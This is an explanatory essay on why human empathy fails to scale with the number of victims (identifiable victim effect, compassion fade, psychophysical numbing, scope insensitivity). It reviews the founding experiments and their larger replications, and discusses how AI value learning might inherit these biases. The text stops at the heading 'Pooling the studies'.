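# Why Empathy Fails to Scale with Numbers, and What This Means for AI Value Learning

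## Empathy, belief and reward: the terms of the question

People tend to respond more strongly to one person in need they can picture than to a large number they cannot. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this contrast in 1968, writing that the death of a particular person stirs guilt and awe, but "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) take this line as the start of the modern research.

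A charity can write its appeal either way. Imagine a letter with a photograph of Amina, who is seven and had one small meal yesterday. Now imagine a letter with a single sentence: three million people in Amina's region do not have enough to eat. The sentence covers Amina too, along with everyone in her position, so it ought to be much the worse news. Many readers will still find that the photograph moves them and the sentence doesn't. (The best-known experiments use a pair of appeals very like this one, about a girl called Rokia.)

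The contrast now matters for artificial intelligence because developers want AI systems to act as a caring person would. They could model these systems on the mechanism of human empathy or have them learn from records of human judgement. Either approach might also reproduce the human failure to respond in proportion to the number of people affected.

### Feeling something for a person one has never met

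Readers feel for Amina because they believe she is hungry, though they have never watched her go hungry. *Belief-triggered empathy* is a feeling for another person that comes from believing or imagining how that person fares, without seeing them. A photograph helps, but a description in words is enough. The psychologist Daniel Batson, in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), gives the example of a friend who tells us that she has just lost her job. Some laboratory methods also rely on belief. In the cue-based tasks described in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, volunteers learn from an abstract signal that another person is getting a painful shock or burst of heat, and they see no picture of a hand or a face in pain.

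Everyday English uses "empathy" for several different reactions to such news. The reader may share Amina's feeling and become faintly miserable too. The neuroscientist Tania Singer reserves the word for this case. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, Singer (2025) requires that a person have a feeling similar to the one they observe or imagine in someone else, and know that the other person is its source. Without that knowledge it is emotional contagion, as when one newborn's crying sets off another's. The reader may instead feel concern for Amina, being sorry that she is hungry and wanting her to eat. Researchers call this sympathy, compassion or empathic concern, more or less interchangeably. Or the letter may just upset the reader, a reaction called personal distress.

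Concern and distress differ in what would end them. A reader who is concerned for Amina will be satisfied only if she gets food, whereas a distressed reader can also get relief by throwing the letter away.

Researchers disagree about whether concern depends on a shared feeling. Batson's example of the friend was part of a reply to the primatologist Frans de Waal. As Batson reads de Waal's model, one must feel *as* another feels before one can feel *for* them. Batson doubts this, and adds the case of an unconscious accident victim, who has no feeling to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* leaves room for his view, since it allows that a detached recognition that someone is in need might be enough for sympathy. If so, an AI would not have to feel anything like hunger to have a state that functions as concern. It would need a belief about Amina and something that responds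 to that belief.

### Five overlapping effects

Researchers use several terms, inconsistently, for how help changes as people become less vivid or more numerous. The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more help to a specific described person than to people described by statistics. It is hard to isolate because the two kinds of victim differ in several ways. Small and Loewenstein explain that an identified victim is more vivid, is certainly rather than probably in trouble, is already in trouble when the donor decides, and makes up the whole of her own reference group. Even a name reveals something, such as her sex, that might win sympathy by itself. To avoid these problems, Small and Loewenstein used a fundraising letter for a family's new house, which said that the charity either had already chosen the family from a list or was about to. Neither version told the donor which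 family it was.

The *singularity effect* is people's tendency to help one identified person more than an identified group with the same need. In *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) designed their experiments to separate this effect from that of identification. They independently varied whether the appeal concerned one sick child or eight and whether it included details such as names and pictures.

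*Compassion fade* is a fall in feeling or help as the number in need rises. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) use the term for both emotion and behaviour in *Compassion Fade*. The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?* applies it to any preference for one sufferer over a large group with the same needs, which makes the singularity effect a special case.

*Psychophysical numbing* is the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. The term comes from Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues' *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). They took the idea from the psychology of perception, where one more lamp seems to make less difference the brighter a room already is. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* lists "proportion dominance", "the reference group effect" and "drop-in-the-bucket thinking" as other names for the same or nearly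 the same effect.

*Scope insensitivity*, finally, means valuing a benefit much the same however many individuals it reaches.

*Salience distortion*, a broader term, means giving more weight to a case because it is vivid, near or named, when the stakes are equal. It covers the part of the problem that doesn't involve numbers.

Some invented figures show how much these effects can differ. Suppose a charity sends five letters, each to a different group of a thousand people, and asks recipients the most they would give to have the meals described in their letter delivered.

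| Letter | Children in need | Children the meals would feed | Average gift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Amina, with name and photograph | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| B. Amina and seven others, all with names and photographs | 8 | 8 | $10 |
| C. Eight children, no details | 8 | 8 | $6 |
| D. Eighty children, no details | 80 | 80 | $6 |
| E. Eight of eighty children, no details | 80 | 8 | $6 |

These donors show the identifiable victim effect, because they give $10 for Amina and $6 for the eight anonymous children. They are also scope insensitive, because they give no more to feed eighty children than to feed eight (D against C). They show no singularity effect, because they give no more for Amina when she is alone than when she is with others (A against B). They show no compassion fade either, because no gift falls as the number in need rises. Nor do they show psychophysical numbing, because they give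 $6 for eight meals whether eight children need them or eighty do (C against E).

If the gift for letter E were $3, the example would show numbing. It would also show compassion fade, because more children in need would bring in less money for the same meals. There would still be no singularity effect. But letters A and B brought in the same amount, which is itself a failure to respond to seven extra children. So a study that looks for a singularity effect and finds none has not shown that people respond properly to numbers.

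### Number at risk and number helped

The two middle columns of the table are easy to confuse. The *number at risk* is how many people face a harm, and the *number helped* is how many people a given act would benefit.

A gift that feeds one child does the same good whether ten children are hungry or ten million. Somebody who sends $20 in both cases has not overlooked anything, because the $20 buys the same food. In an example from Västfjäll and colleagues, a donation would save one woman in danger. Then 87 other people turn out to be in danger too, but the same donation would still save the same woman. Saving her is worth as much as it was before. A smaller gift would therefore need explaining, and on the face of it a larger one would too. *Quantitative biases (the ‘distorted altruist’)* summarises Jonathan Baron, who accordingly treats the number at risk as an irrelevant factor that contaminates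 people's judgement of quantity.

Giving the same amount looks much more like a mistake when the number of people helped changes. In Kogut and Ritov's scenario, 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) will pay for a drug that saves either one sick child or all eight, so each shekel given to the group helps save eight times as many children. The drug also reaches either everyone in the group or no one, so differences in the proportion saved don't affect the comparison. Even here, giving the same amount is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems. A student with $20 to spare might give all of it in either case while thinking it far more important to save the eight. What people give can differ from what they think the help is worth, and a small budget can hide that difference.

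Definitions in the literature do not always respect the distinction. The online essay *Scope Insensitivity* defines its subject by the scope of the altruistic action, meaning the number saved. An article with the same main title, by Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), *Scope Insensitivity*, defines it by the number of people at risk. Its standard for an unbiased response is

*R* = *X* × *N*

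where *N* is the number of victims, *X* is the response to one victim and *R* is the total aid. This treats every life equally, but it assumes that saving one more person costs the same however many are in danger, as Dickert and colleagues acknowledge. It also makes most sense for someone who can actually reach the extra victims. A government deciding how much grain to ship is often in that position, and a donor with $20 usually isn't.

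To describe numbing, Dickert and colleagues raise *N* to a power *b* between 0 and 1:

*R* = *X* × *N*ᵇ

If *b* = ½ and concern for one person counts as 1, concern for a hundred people is 10, where the linear rule would give 100. Saving all hundred is then worth only ten times as much as saving one person who was in danger alone, which is moderate scope insensitivity. Psychophysical numbing appears when only one of the hundred is saved. Concern drops from 10 to about 9.95, so the rescue is worth about 0.05, a twentieth of what it would have been worth had nobody else been in danger. The same curve produces both effects, which helps to explain why people confuse them, but scope insensitivity depends on the number of people helped, while psychophysical numbing depends on the number left at risk.

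With a negative power, *R* = *X* × *N*⁻ᵇ, the response shrinks as the number of victims grows. At *b* = ½, a hundred victims would get a tenth of the response that one would. Dickert and colleagues call this "psychic numbing" and credit the model to the psychologist Paul Slovic. The formula expresses compassion fade, which is a much stronger claim than that concern levels off.

All of these formulas assume *aggregation*, which means combining the welfare or claims of many individuals into one overall value. Some philosophers reject aggregation for at least some choices, so the straight line is not the obvious standard for them either.

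### One at a time or side by side

The five letters went to five separate groups, so nobody could compare them. This is *separate evaluation*, in which people judge options one at a time. In *joint evaluation*, they judge options side by side. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) illustrates the difference with a borrowed example about two second-hand dictionaries. One has 5,000 entries and is in mint condition, and the other has 10,000 entries and a torn cover. A shopper who sees only the second can easily judge its cover but has little idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Seeing both books makes the number easier to judge. Likewise, people who see a single appeal can judge a photograph more easily than a count of victims.

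Erlandsson also distinguishes a weak from a strong form of each effect. For example, the weak form is a preference for saving three identified patients over three unidentified ones, which doesn't change how many people are saved. In the strong form, people prefer to save one identified patient over three unidentified ones, so acting on the preference saves two fewer people.

Studies use different currencies and scales, so researchers often report the *effect size d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If the average gift is $10 for letter A and $6 for letter C, and the standard deviation within each group is $8, then *d* is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores are bell-shaped and *d* is 0.2, a random person from the higher group scores higher than a random person from the lower group about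 56% of the time. Some pooled analyses report a correlation, *r*, instead. For small effects and groups of equal size, *d* is roughly twice *r*.

### How an AI could acquire the pattern

A *reward*, in the technical sense, is a signal in a brain or a trained AI that strengthens the thoughts or actions that came before it. It is not what the animal or machine is pursuing. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, explains in *Social drives 1* (2025) that cheese is not itself a reward, but eating it will probably cause reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain. A *belief-conditioned prosocial reward* is one that depends on what the agent currently believes about others' welfare. Byrnes conjectures that people have such a signal, and that it fires when they think of a suffering friend, even one who is far away.

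*Value learning* is any method by which an AI gets its goals from human choices, ratings, texts or a designed reward. Many of these methods use a *reward model*, a network that developers train to predict which outputs people prefer and then use to train another model.

The human pattern could get into an AI through the design of its reward. Engineers might decide that human sympathy is worth copying and build a signal that turns negative when the system believes someone is suffering. Their design would also determine, intentionally or not, how the signal changes when the system believes three million people are suffering. If the signal doesn't depend on the number of people, the AI could neglect numbers even if it had never been trained on human writing about charity.

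A model could also learn the pattern from its training data. Developers first train language models to predict huge amounts of human text, including fundraising letters and news stories about single victims. People then rate or compare the models' answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. If writers focus on a single child and raters like answers that do the same, the model can learn this habit without anyone building in empathy, whether or not anything inside it resembles concern.

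The two routes call for different kinds of evidence. A reward built on Byrnes's conjecture is a proposal, so researchers must assess it mostly by reasoning about what such a signal would reinforce. Language models already exist, so a researcher can give one the five letters, each in a separate conversation, and ask how much to send.

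## Experiments on people: one victim and many

Most of the founding experiments use the same design. Researchers pay students or passers-by a small sum, show each of them one version of an appeal, and count how much of the money they put in a donation envelope. In the cheaper variant, participants receive no money and only write down what they would give.

Many of these original experiments had about thirty people per version of the appeal. Other researchers later repeated several of them with much larger samples, and some of the effects did not reappear. Those replications, described next, are a better guide to the size of the effects. The details of the originals still matter because the experiments made quite different comparisons, though people often cite them as if they all showed the same thing.

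### A stranger known only by a number

Small and Loewenstein wanted to know whether people give more to a particular person even when they know nothing about that person. At Carnegie Mellon University, students each received $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost theirs by drawing a card marked "LOSE". Those who kept their money could give some of it to one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. The 39 who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the 37 who drew afterwards gave $2.12. The difference is a *d* of about 0.6, which is large given that the givers learned nothing about the recipient from the number. About the same share of each group gave nothing. The difference came from the size of the gifts, with 46% of those who drew first giving at least half their money, against 19%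 of the others.

The field test used the charity's letter about a new house. In public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people read it after earning $5 for a survey. They gave $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it was still about to choose. Here *d* is only about 0.26, and *p* is 0.05, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about one time in twenty if the wording made no difference. (By convention, researchers call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, so this one is on the line.)

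Real charity appeals give donors far more than a preselected victim. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) compared two kinds of appeal that charities actually choose between. Some people read about Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl, and others read statistics about large numbers of starving people. Those who read about Rokia gave more, but the appeals differed in too many ways to isolate the reason.

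In a series of field experiments, the researchers tried to correct this pattern by teaching people about the discrepancy, or priming them to notice it, before they decided what to give. The gap narrowed, but only because people gave less to Rokia. They gave no more to the statistical victims, so the charity received less money overall. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", the researchers commented, as quoted in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Dickert and colleagues note in their review that putting statistics next to Rokia's story also reduced gifts to her.

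People who learned of the inconsistency seem to have concluded that their sympathy for Rokia was a mistake, but they did not shift some of their generosity from her to the millions. Deliberation could reduce a feeling they already had, but it did not create one for the larger group.

### One sick child or eight

In their first experiment, Kogut and Ritov asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give to the appeal for one sick child or for eight. Saving the one child or all eight would cost the same total, 1.5 million shekels. The average answer depended on how much the students learned about the children.

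| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only that the child or children were sick | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Details about the eight children made little difference to what students offered them, as the right-hand column shows. A photograph of one child raised the offer well above what she got without details. A name without a photograph had no statistically clear effect. The dip to 26 is probably noise, because each cell had only about thirty students and their answers varied enormously.

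The top row is arguably the more troubling one. When students knew only that the children were dying, they offered about the same amount to save eight as to save one. This is scope insensitivity without a singularity effect. Adding the photograph produced a singularity effect as well.

A similar contrast appeared when people gave real money. Kogut and Ritov (2005, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*) paid 153 students 20 shekels each for another task and then showed them the appeal. Students gave an average of 10.71 shekels for one identified child and 5.03 for eight identified children, a *d* of about 0.9. When the appeal left out names and pictures, they gave 6.59 for the single child and 8.17 for the eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Identifying the eight children therefore lowered the gifts to them, which surprised the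 researchers because their theory did not predict it.

Donors may have given more to the single child because they thought one family would find it harder than eight to raise 1.5 million shekels. To test this, Kogut and Ritov asked another 166 students how likely it was that the money would be found, and the answers were nearly the same for every version. They then set the amount needed at 200,000 shekels for one child and 1.6 million for eight, so that each child cost the same to save. Another 67 students still offered more for the single child (about 39 shekels, compared with 28 for the eight), though this time the donations were hypothetical.

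In the next experiment, some of the 185 students saw one appeal and others saw both. This time the appeals were for one child and for a group of the other seven. Students who saw only one appeal again gave more to the single child, on average 9.50 shekels compared with 5.60 for the seven. Students who saw both could divide their money as they liked, and gave on average 2.45 to the child and 3.04 to the group, which is no reliable difference. More than half of those who gave anything split it equally.

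A preference for the group appeared only when students had to choose one appeal or the other. The average gifts were then 5.29 for the seven and 2.29 for the one. (The paper's text has 43 of 62 students choosing the group and 19 the child, but a third of the students gave nothing, and the reported percentages imply something closer to 28 and 14. Either way, the group won by about two to one.)

Joint evaluation therefore reverses the singularity effect only when people are forced to choose, a condition the usual summary omits. Students who could split their money mostly divided it equally between the child and the group, so each member of the group got a seventh of what the child got. Students who saw both appeals gave an average total of 5.49 shekels when they could split the money and 7.58 when they had to choose, both less than the 9.50 given when the single child appeared alone. As with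 the lesson about Rokia, much of the correction came from giving less to the individual.

A final experiment in the same paper suggests that need matters too. This time the children were gifted two-year-olds who could join an expensive study programme. The number of children and the details given about them affected what 227 students offered only when the families were poor, and even that result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059).

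### Thousands of refugees, thousands of birds

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used numbers too large to picture, and varied the number of people at risk while holding the number helped constant. They asked 54 students to imagine being officials of a small, developing country who were considering four programmes. Two were domestic programmes, one to create jobs and one to repair roads. The other two would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared the programmes in pairs, but never compared the two camp programmes with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, they slightly preferred helping the small camp to the domestic programmes (+0.45) and slightly preferred the domestic programmes to helping the large camp (−0.20).

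These are small numbers on a thirteen-point scale, but the answers to a direct question are more striking. Right after confirming that both programmes would save the same number of people, 44% of the students said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% saw no difference and 14% preferred the larger camp.

Few students cited the risk of riots or contagion as a practical reason to prefer the smaller camp. Handing out a little water in an enormous, desperate camp could start a riot, but only one student mentioned this. Seven mentioned that people cured of cholera could catch it again, and several of them used this as an argument for the larger camp.

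In a second experiment, 162 students considered whether to send a camp a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane 93% of the time to a small camp and 59% to a large one. Camp size had a much bigger effect than in the first experiment, and it affected decisions as well as ratings. But the students also knew what percentage of the camp's need each plane would meet, which made it easy to judge by proportion.

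In the third experiment, the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. First, 165 students imagined heading a medical foundation and said how many lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. The three diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives saved for diseases that killed more people, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% required the same number for every disease, with a median of just 100. The same students then ranked three treatments with the numbers of lives saved shown side by side. Most now ranked them by lives saved, and only about 16% by the proportion saved.

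Framing can have an even larger effect. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe earlier work by Summers, Slovic and others on how large the death tolls of wars seem to people. The perceived size grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with ten times the deaths seemed only about twice as big. When the researchers expressed the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so people were evidently able to respond almost in proportion when the numbers were a manageable size.

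A well-known study about birds varied the number helped instead. As Kogut and Ritov recount, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) told people that migrating birds drown in uncovered oil ponds and asked what they would pay for nets to prevent it. Different groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way. The online essay *Scope Insensitivity* gives the average answers as $80, $78 and $88, so people offered 10% more when the number of birds was a hundred times larger.

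An answer like $80 is hard to interpret, because none of the respondents had to pay, none saw the other versions, and few are likely to have had any prior idea of what a bird is worth. Kogut and Ritov follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others in reading such figures as people's attitudes toward birds, expressed in dollars. They also cite an example in which people would pay more to protect the turtles on the Mexican coast than to protect all the reptiles there, including the turtles. The problem extends to human lives. Baron and Greene found in 1996 that people would not pay significantly more to save ten times as many.

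### From one child to two

These experiments compare one person with eight, or thousands with hundreds of thousands. Västfjäll and colleagues asked how soon the decline begins and concluded that it may start with the second child. Some of their evidence is much stronger than the rest.

In the first study, 208 Swedish students received an appeal for Rokia, for a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or for both, and could make a hypothetical donation of up to 70 crowns. They offered an average of 37.7 crowns for one child and 26.3 for two, and felt somewhat better about giving to one. Judging by the test statistics, the effect size (*d*) is about 0.9.

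The researchers then repeated the comparison with real gifts. They paid 168 students 70 crowns each in coins for an unrelated survey and gave them the appeal with an envelope. The average gift was 24.5 crowns for one child and 21.5 for two. The gap shrank from 30% to 12%, and *d* fell to about 0.26. Västfjäll and colleagues report this difference as significant, but it is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, *p* is about 0.10. This result alone would not justify confidence that compassion fades at the second child.

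They also argue that feeling explains the gap, because the number of children no longer predicted how much people gave once they controlled for ratings of feeling. But the students in the real-gift study rated how they felt about donating after they had donated, so those who gave generously may well have felt better because they had given.

The second study partly avoids this problem by using facial muscle activity to measure feeling. Electrodes recorded the zygomaticus major, the cheek muscle used in smiling, while 107 students looked at one, two or eight identified children and decided how much to give. Every student saw all three group sizes, and one of their decisions, drawn at random, was carried out. Gifts fell from 24.9 crowns for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Activity in the smiling muscle, in standardised units, fell from 0.41 to 0.12 and then to 0.09, so nearly all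 of the drop was between one child and two. Activity in the frowning muscle showed no reliable trend. Students whose smiling muscle was more active tended to give more, most clearly when there was a single child.

The decline in gifts is statistically solid because each student served as their own comparison, but it is tiny. The more striking result is that gifts did not grow with the number of children. Eight children together received slightly less than one child alone, or under 3 crowns each. The muscle activity, a faint smile at a picture of a hungry child, may reflect tenderness towards the child or pleasure at the thought of helping. The researchers mention both explanations.

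In the third study, 131 students made hypothetical offers for one child, for two or eight unrelated children, or for two or eight children who formed a family and appeared together in one photograph. Offers for unrelated children showed the familiar decline, from 31.8 crowns for one child to 25.9 for two and 20.0 for eight. Offers for families stayed about level, at 32.9 crowns for two children and 32.1 for eight.

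This is often called a reversal of compassion fade, and the contrast for eight children is fairly clear (for two children, it is again significant only on a one-sided test). But presenting the eight as a family only brought them up to the level of one child. The label may also have done more than make the children seem like a unit, because students thought the eight needed help more when they were siblings (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). That is reasonable, since a family with eight hungry children sounds worse off than eight families with one each.

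In the last study, which was about deaths rather than gifts, 559 students at the University of Oregon chose between two plans for dealing with a hypothetical train leaking poison gas. Under the first plan, either 60 or 40 people would die, with equal chances. Under the second, either 150 people or none would die, also with equal chances. More people would die on average under the second plan (75 rather than 50), yet about half the students chose it. In other versions, one, two or three engineers, shown with names and portraits, would die even in the second plan's better outcome. Support for that plan was 34% with one engineer, 33% with two and 40% with three.

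Västfjäll and colleagues attribute the drop at the first engineer to an aversion to losing one identified person. However, the first death also removes the chance that nobody dies, and many students said that this chance had attracted them. The experiment had no version with one unnamed victim, which would have separated the two explanations.

### Why feeling might not keep up

Slovic's explanation in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) is that people lack the capacity to feel strongly for many others at once. Feeling for others depends on attention and mental images, and people can attend to and picture one person far better than a crowd, so their feeling for a crowd is weak from the outset. If he is right, compassion should fade in nearly everyone as the number of victims grows, whether or not anyone asks them for money. Distractions should weaken sympathy, and presenting many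 people as a single unit should strengthen it.

Several findings fit this explanation, including the one about the family in a single photograph. Dickert and Slovic, in *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy*, found that people felt more sympathy for a child while looking at her than when judging from memory, and less when other children were in view. In an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich, people who saw photographs of pandas gave about as much for one panda as for four. When people calculated instead of consulting their feelings, their responses were closer to proportional to the number.

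Cameron and Payne, in *Escaping Affect* (2011), argued that people could feel more for many victims than for one but stop themselves. Faced with eight suffering children, people expect to give a lot of money or feel a lot of distress, so they dampen their feelings in advance. If so, compassion should fade only when people have a reason to avoid it and are good at controlling their emotions.

To test the first part, Cameron and Payne showed 120 students either one child or eight children from Darfur and told half of the students that they would later be asked about donating. Students who were not told this felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected the question felt slightly more for the one child, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28). Expecting the question did change how the number of children affected compassion (*p* = 0.03), but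 the experiment did not clearly produce the drop in compassion that the theory was meant to explain.

In the second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were about one, four or eight children. Those who described themselves as good at managing their emotions were less upset about the larger groups, while those who described themselves as bad at it showed no reliable difference. Feelings about the groups never rose and then fell, so if people were suppressing their feelings, they did so before the feelings arose. In a third experiment, the researchers told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel. By the second half of the minute, the detached students were more upset about one child than about eight, while the others showed no clear difference. But the most useful test is a direct comparison of how the two groups of students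 felt about the eight children, and that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.32).

Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first of these experiments online with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and the warning about donations made no difference to this (*p* = 0.91). But the warning may not have worked as intended. More than half of the people who were told nothing about donating expected a request anyway, presumably because pictures of suffering children usually come with one, and a third of those who were warned did not expect one.

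The paper gives the capacity account little support, even though Slovic and Västfjäll co-wrote it. People felt more when they looked at photographs of eight separate children, whereas the capacity account predicts that feeling peaks at one person. The paper also doesn't address the experiments on emotional skill and on instructions, so the regulation account has lost its most quoted piece of evidence but keeps the rest.

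A less psychological explanation is that people give less because they think their money will achieve less. Ten dollars may rescue Amina but would make little difference to three million people. If so, donations should depend on how much good donors think they will do, and should fall when an appeal mentions people the money can't reach. Dickert and colleagues cite evidence for both predictions. In experiments by Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström, the preference for saving a high proportion of victims went along with a belief that such help was more useful. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga found that learning about victims they couldn't help made people less willing to help those they could.

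Perceived impact seems to explain the refugee camp results well, since the same plane met 45% of a small camp's need and 2% of a large one's. It is a weaker explanation of why people respond more to one child than to two or eight. Västfjäll and colleagues found that students thought their money was slightly less likely to make a real difference to two children than to one, but this belief did not account for the smaller gifts. Kogut and Ritov's single child kept her advantage when every child cost the same to help, and Cameron and Payne found that students thought help was about equally effective for one child and for eight. These checks rest on one or two rating questions or on hypothetical gifts, so they are not conclusive. Still, there is no reason to expect all of the effects to have the same cause. A donor could neglect the large camp because meeting 2% of its need seems useless, and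 favour the single child because she is an identifiable person.

Researchers who think feeling is the cause disagree about which feeling it is. In a real-money experiment by Kogut and Ritov, 78 students gave on average 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight. They also reported more distress (being worried, upset and sad) over the one child, and the more distressed students gave more. Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ between one child and eight. Västfjäll and colleagues found almost the opposite, since positive feeling predicted donations and negative feeling did not. Kogut and Ritov leave open whether their students were distressed for the child or simply upset, and they suspect that people report sympathy partly because they think they ought to.

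In *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020), Ye, Heldmann and colleagues scanned the brains of 21 young Germans while they listened to 20 short stories in the style of radio news. Half of the stories described neutral events and half described terrible ones, and each involved either one person or many. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is often active when people consider someone else's point of view, responded more strongly to stories about one person, including neutral stories such as one about a museum guide who copies artwork.

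Nobody asked these listeners for money, so they had little reason to hold back their feelings, and the result therefore fits slightly better with limited capacity than with regulation. But it falls well short of supporting the paper's title. Ye and colleagues did not measure helping, and a story about one person may engage this region just because it offers a definite point of view to take. The right anterior insula, which they associate with sharing another's feelings, responded to how terrible the story was but not to the number of people in it. The scans therefore suggest that people think about one mind more readily than about many, but they don't show that people feel less for the many or that this is why they give less.

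The preference for a single victim seems to vary with people's values, which one would not expect if limited capacity were the only cause. In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) studied collectivist values, which stress how much people depend on and belong to one another. Participants from Bedouin and Western Israeli cultures considered an appeal for either one child or eight children who needed an expensive medicine. Collectivists were more likely to give similar amounts in the two cases. Their values seem to have weakened the preference for the single child without making them give more for eight. This may still fit Slovic's account if collectivists see the eight children as one group, as the Swedish students saw a family.

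## Replications, pooled studies and real donations

An experiment with thirty people per version of an appeal can detect only a large effect, because a difference between groups that small is significant only if *d* is at least about 0.5. If the true *d* were 0.1, roughly one such experiment in fifteen would give a significant result, and that result would overstate the effect at least fivefold. Journals have long preferred significant results, so a run of small published experiments can make a weak effect look strong even if every researcher was honest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1, researchers need nearly 1,600 people per version.

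Some of the teams that repeated the original experiments with larger samples also preregistered their work. They published their plan before collecting the data, so they could not later choose the analysis that made their results look best.

### The founding experiments, repeated

In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's hypothetical comparisons of one sick child with eight. The original had a little over a hundred Israeli students, and the repeat had 1,835 Americans after exclusions. The Americans read that $500,000 would pay for a drug to save either the one child or all eight, and said how much they would give out of an imagined $5 payment. Some saw names, ages and photographs, and others did not.

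In the original study, identifying details raised offers for a single child but not for a group, and this pattern accounted for about 6% of the variation in offers. In the replication, it accounted for essentially none. People offered about the same for one child as for eight, with or without the details, and reported about the same distress and sympathy.

Majumder and colleagues told some participants that the identified children were American and others that they were Russian. Participants offered less for the Russian children (*d* = 0.24) and felt less upset about them. The experiment could therefore detect a modest preference, and it found that these donors cared about nationality but apparently not about number.

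The replication capped offers at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum. In one condition about 36% of people offered the full $5, so the cap may have hidden a preference among the most generous. But it can't explain why distress and sympathy, which participants rated on separate scales, also did not vary with the number of children.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the Rokia experiment by Small and colleagues, using hypothetical gifts, and found no identifiable victim effect. Their margin of error includes a *d* of up to about 0.11, so Rokia could still have a slight advantage but not a large one. The replication also casts doubt on the finding that learning about the effect makes people callous, because participants had no extra sympathy for Rokia that learning about it could reduce.

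Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, had already tried to make the Rokia comparison fairer. In the original study, the appeal for Rokia included her photograph, her story and an explanation of how a gift would help her, while the statistical appeal had only bullet points. Hart and colleagues gave 1,085 Americans almost identical texts, except that one version replaced Rokia's name with "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each text appeared with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Participants said how much of a $50 prize they would donate if they won it in a draw. They offered $7.89 on average, and it made no difference whether the text was about one girl or many (*p* = 0.96).

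In another experiment, Hart and colleagues showed 924 people an appeal about one named single mother, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or millions of mothers with one named example. The four appeals produced no reliable differences in gifts, feelings, support for government aid or willingness to volunteer. The researchers acknowledge that both experiments could have missed a very small effect.

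*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people. Västfjäll had led the original work on compassion fade, so the team was unlikely to be looking for a failure. In the first study, 984 Americans imagined an email from a kindergarten that wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children. They offered an average of $64 when the email included a photograph of one of the girls and $73 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

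The second study added a name, Laura, and a few sentences about her parents' struggle to pay for rent and food. People who only rated their feelings were more moved by the identified versions, but a separate group who decided how much to donate offered no more in response to them. In a later study about childhood cancer, some people read a letter from parents to the child they had lost, and others read a description of a hospital's work. The letter stirred stronger feelings but drew smaller donations.

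Identifying a victim may still affect what people feel, even if it does little to change how much they give. Moche and colleagues also found that people offered more when they had to rate their feelings before deciding on a gift. This complicates the older experiments in which researchers measured both feelings and donations and then argued that feeling explained giving, because asking about feelings can change how they relate to giving.

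The evidence on psychophysical numbing is more confusing. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, which were about water for refugee camps. In all three attempts at the first experiment, people placed more value on saving 4,500 lives when 250,000 were at risk than when 11,000 were, the opposite of the original result. A public database of replications lists the project's overall outcome as mixed.

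Ziano and colleagues call this opposite effect sensitization. It requires a power *b* above 1 in the formula *R* = *X* × *N*ᵇ. Some people may have favoured the larger camp because, for example, they thought the worse emergency should come first. But we would not expect this result if each extra life at risk generally lowers the value people place on the others.

### Pooling the studies

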